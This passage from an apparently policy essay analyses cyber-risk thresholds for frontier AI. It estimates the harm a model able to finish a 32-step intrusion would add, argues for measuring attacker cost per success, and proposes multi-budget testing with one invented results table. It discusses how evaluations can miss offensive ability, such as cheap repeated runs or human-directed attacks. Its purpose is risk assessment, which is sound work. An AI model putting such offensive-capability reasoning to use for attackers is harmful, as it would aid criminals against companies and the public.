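To bring a public model below $1 billion, safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of attackers' effective access.

Only two of the inputs come from outside evidence. One is the baseline of $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, which Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti estimated in 2026 from surveys of victims and from security spending. The researchers chose the number of attempts, success rate and harm for each of the ten kinds of attack so that the total would match this figure. The other is the 60% success rate, which comes from a later evaluation in which Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten in April.

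The researchers make clear that they assumed the extra attempts, the release multipliers and the success rates for the other kinds of attack. They also assume that a success rate from a test network with no defenders applies to real companies. They calculated the same probability a second way, by multiplying the success rates of each step in the SaferAI ransomware scenario, and got 8.4%. With that figure, the $12 billion falls to about $1.7 billion.

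### How far to trust the $67.9 billion

A 0.2% rise in a $500 billion baseline is enough to cross the $1 billion threshold. But the 90% interval for the baseline runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Nobody could detect an extra $1 billion of harm from AI in next year's total, so a government could not check afterward whether a model had crossed the threshold.

The verdict on Mythos Preview depends far more on the assumed number of extra attempts than on the baseline. Even with a baseline of $100 billion, the public API would add $13.6 billion. The researchers assumed that AI adds 10% to 20% more attempts for the six kinds of attack that make up nearly all the total. If each of those percentages were 68 times smaller, for example 0.15% instead of 10% for ransomware against large companies, the total would be $1 billion. An attacker cost curve is supposed to help predict the number of extra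 attempts, but this calculation includes no price.

The total also does little to distinguish dangerous models from others. By this method, a model that never finishes the 32-step attack still adds $49.9 billion, nearly 50 times the threshold. GPT-5.5, which finished the attack in two of ten attempts, adds $55.9 billion. Most of each total comes from phishing, common malware, email fraud and ransomware against small companies, and the researchers used the same assumptions for these regardless of the model's test score. Almost any model would therefore exceed the threshold.

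The estimate may be too low because it counts only the harm from extra attempts. If existing ransomware gangs also used the model and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, then 60% of all 55,000 attempts would succeed, and the harm from attacks on large companies would rise by $32 billion instead of $12 billion. The estimate may also be too high because it leaves out any benefit defenders get from AI. Anterola and colleagues tested this by assuming that defenders cancel all the added harm from the more common attacks, and about $18 billion of added harm remained.

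A more basic problem with the comparison to SB 53, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the law's figure is for a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total. The 3,000 extra ransomware attacks do $12 billion of harm in total but average about $4 million each, far below the law's $1 billion. Of the ten kinds of attack, only disrupting critical infrastructure and compromising a whole country's systems average more than $1 billion per success. Under the researchers' assumptions, Mythos Preview would add about 0.0026 successful attacks of these two kinds a year, or one roughly every 380 years.

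That figure leaves out unusually large attacks of other kinds. Attacks through a software supplier, for example, average $500 million, and the model would add about one every three years, so some could pass $1 billion. The same assumptions put Mythos Preview 68 times over the threshold by yearly total but suggest that a billion-dollar incident would be rare, so a threshold would have to specify whether it applies to yearly totals or single incidents. The two amounts also cover different costs, since the baseline includes spending on security and SB 53 counts damage to property.

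### Reasons to count cost

A fall in price can make an ability more dangerous even if no model becomes more capable. Suppose a model can carry out an intrusion for $5,000, too much for a gang that expects $2,000 from each victim. If the price falls 13-fold in a year, the intrusion will cost about $385 and the gang will make a profit, though the model's test score hasn't changed. Google reassesses a new version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and a price cut alone meets neither condition.

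A threshold that ignores cost can be too strict. A model that can find a serious flaw only by using $1 million of tokens is of little use to most criminals, and restricting it would also keep it from defenders, who might be willing to pay.

A test result can also mislead if it doesn't include the budget. A model that succeeds in 1% of runs has a 90% chance of failing all ten runs of a test. After ten failures, the developer would probably report that the model can't do the task. But an attacker who pays for 100 runs has a 63% chance of at least one success. At $85 a run, AISI's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, those runs would cost $8,500, which any well-funded gang could afford.

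Tests of complete intrusions can also miss cheaper attacks that a person still directs. Irregular criticizes early tests for this, since a model that halves an expert's work can still score zero on them. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argues that OpenAI's High threshold requires automation, and that AI could greatly help human attackers before it can automate attacks. The threshold describes a model that removes bottlenecks "including by automating" attacks, which can also cover a model that only speeds people up. But its examples are all of automation, so OpenAI could read it either way.

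### Reasons to be wary of it

A state that wants to get into a particular network, or a group like Aum Shinrikyo, may not care whether an attack costs $2,000 or $2 million. If a threshold applied only to models cheaper than a human expert, it would exempt a model that cost ten times as much but could do something no available expert could. This is a strong reason to keep price out of OpenAI's Tier 3 and the thresholds for biological weapons. The argument is weaker for ordinary cybercrime, where attackers need to make money.

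Cost estimates also go out of date quickly, as they did in Xint's browser test. A threshold of $1,000 per successful intrusion, for example, could need revising several times a year. Spending thresholds for developers have a similar weakness. Anthropic (2026) proposed that US regulation should cover models with dangerous abilities, using revenue and spending thresholds to identify the largest developers. These thresholds were based on what it currently takes to train such a model. If training gets cheaper, smaller developers will be able to build one while staying below them.

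A developer could also avoid crossing a price-based threshold by charging more. The higher price would not stop an attacker who used stolen accounts or bought the same ability for less from another company.

Finally, a developer who based a cost threshold on tokens would rate a gang as more dangerous every time token prices fell, even if the gang could not collect more money because laundering was its bottleneck. To avoid this, the developer would need to estimate the cost of the whole attack, which is much harder than adding up the cost of tokens.

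Murray and colleagues criticize capability thresholds because a developer who never measures risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce that risk. But a limit on expected harm would be hard to apply with estimates like theirs. The top of their interval for a single ransomware scenario is 200 times the bottom, so almost any plausible limit would fall inside it.

### Using risk estimates to choose what to test

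Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose a middle position in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which state how much risk is too much. A risk threshold could, for example, limit how far AI may raise the chance that criminals do a given amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds better founded in principle but harder to apply reliably, so they recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk estimates could have a more direct role if they become more reliable.

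This fits how quickly developers have to decide. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. SaferAI's human experts took eight weeks to estimate one ransomware scenario. A company could make such an estimate in advance and use it to choose the tests, but it would hardly have time to make one after a worrying result.

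Developers can consider the attacker's costs during that earlier work. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, advises developers to state what tools, skills and resources an attack requires and to distinguish novices from advanced groups. A developer who has done this knows which attackers could not afford the attack.

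Anterola and colleagues follow Koessler and colleagues' approach. They use the dollar calculation to explain why a model that can finish a whole intrusion deserves attention, but they do not base their proposed threshold on it. They propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model's completion rate on the 32-step network is distinguishable from zero, with 100 million tokens per run and the number of runs fixed in advance.

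This statistical rule does not prevent a single lucky run from triggering the safeguards. The researchers want a lower confidence bound above zero for that purpose, but with the method they chose, the bound is above zero whenever there is at least one success. One completion in ten, for example, gives a 95% interval that starts at about 0.25%. If they required the interval to start above 5%, a model would need three completions in ten to trigger the safeguards. This stricter rule would miss more of the dangerous models, so the single-run version may be the better choice.

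Failures are also weak evidence of safety. A model with a true success rate of 20% has an 11% chance of failing ten runs in a row.

### Several budgets instead of one

The fixed budget of 100 million tokens makes results comparable, but it isn't based on what an attacker would pay. Such a run costs roughly $100 to $1,000, while the smallest known demand in the 2025 extortion campaign was $75,000. If one victim in ten pays that much, each break-in is worth $7,500 on average. After $2,500 for labor, laundering and other costs, the gang could spend up to $5,000 on AI per successful break-in without losing money. A developer could test whether the model's cost per successful break-in is below that limit.

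Reporting success at several budgets would make the test useful for assessing more than one kind of attacker. The table gives invented results for 20 runs at each budget.

| AI budget per run | Successes | AI cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 of 20 | not measured |
| $1,000 | 2 of 20 | $10,000 |
| $10,000 | 8 of 20 | $25,000 |

The gang would lose money at either of the two higher budgets. A state that wanted one particular network would care more about the 40% success rate in the last row, and could easily afford that budget. The developer could set one limit on cost per success, for criminals, and another on the success rate at a very large budget, for attackers who don't care about price. Using both limits would address much of the objection about states and keep the information on cost.

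The first row needs more runs. After 20 failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is still 14%, so a success could cost as little as about $720. To rule out a cost below $5,000, the developer would need about 150 failures in a row, which would take $15,000 of tokens. Developers should repeat cheap runs the most, because attackers can repeat them too.

A safety margin can allow for prices falling before the next test. The table shows how much more an attacker will be able to buy with the same money by then, at three rates of price decline. The first two are the low and middle estimates for AI in general, and the third is Roodman and Bye's rate for the newest abilities.

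| Time to next review | 5-fold a year | 13-fold a year | 75-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | 2.9 times |
| 6 months | 2.2 times | 3.6 times | 8.7 times |
| 12 months | 5 times | 13 times | 75 times |

A developer with a limit of $5,000 per success and a review in six months would act once the cost fell below about $18,000 if it expected a 13-fold yearly decline. The $10,000 result in the invented example would already require action. With yearly reviews and the fastest rate of decline, the developer would have to act at $375,000, which would probably flag many models that never become a problem. Testing more often is better than using such a large margin. These rates include cheaper models from other companies, so the price of a particular model may fall more slowly. The human part of the cost may not fall at all.

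Developers already use safety margins, though they don't state them in money. Google sets alert thresholds meant to warn it before a model reaches a critical level, and can adjust them if progress makes the buffer too small. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule that out, and treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Both practices allow for abilities that a test missed, and could also allow for an attacker with a larger budget.

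Review schedules differ more. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, while Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Under the November 2025 version of METR's sample text, the most capable models get a full assessment at least every six months, with some exceptions, and lighter tests during development whenever effective computing power doubles. A developer could likewise repeat the test whenever the cost per success halves, which would be every three to five months if that cost falls 5- to 13-fold a year.

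Market changes can also justify retesting before the scheduled date. When OpenAI approves a model, it records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk might no longer hold. One such condition could be that the AI cost of a successful intrusion falls below $5,000, or that an open-weight model achieves the same result. The developer would then have to review the decision even if it had not changed its own model.
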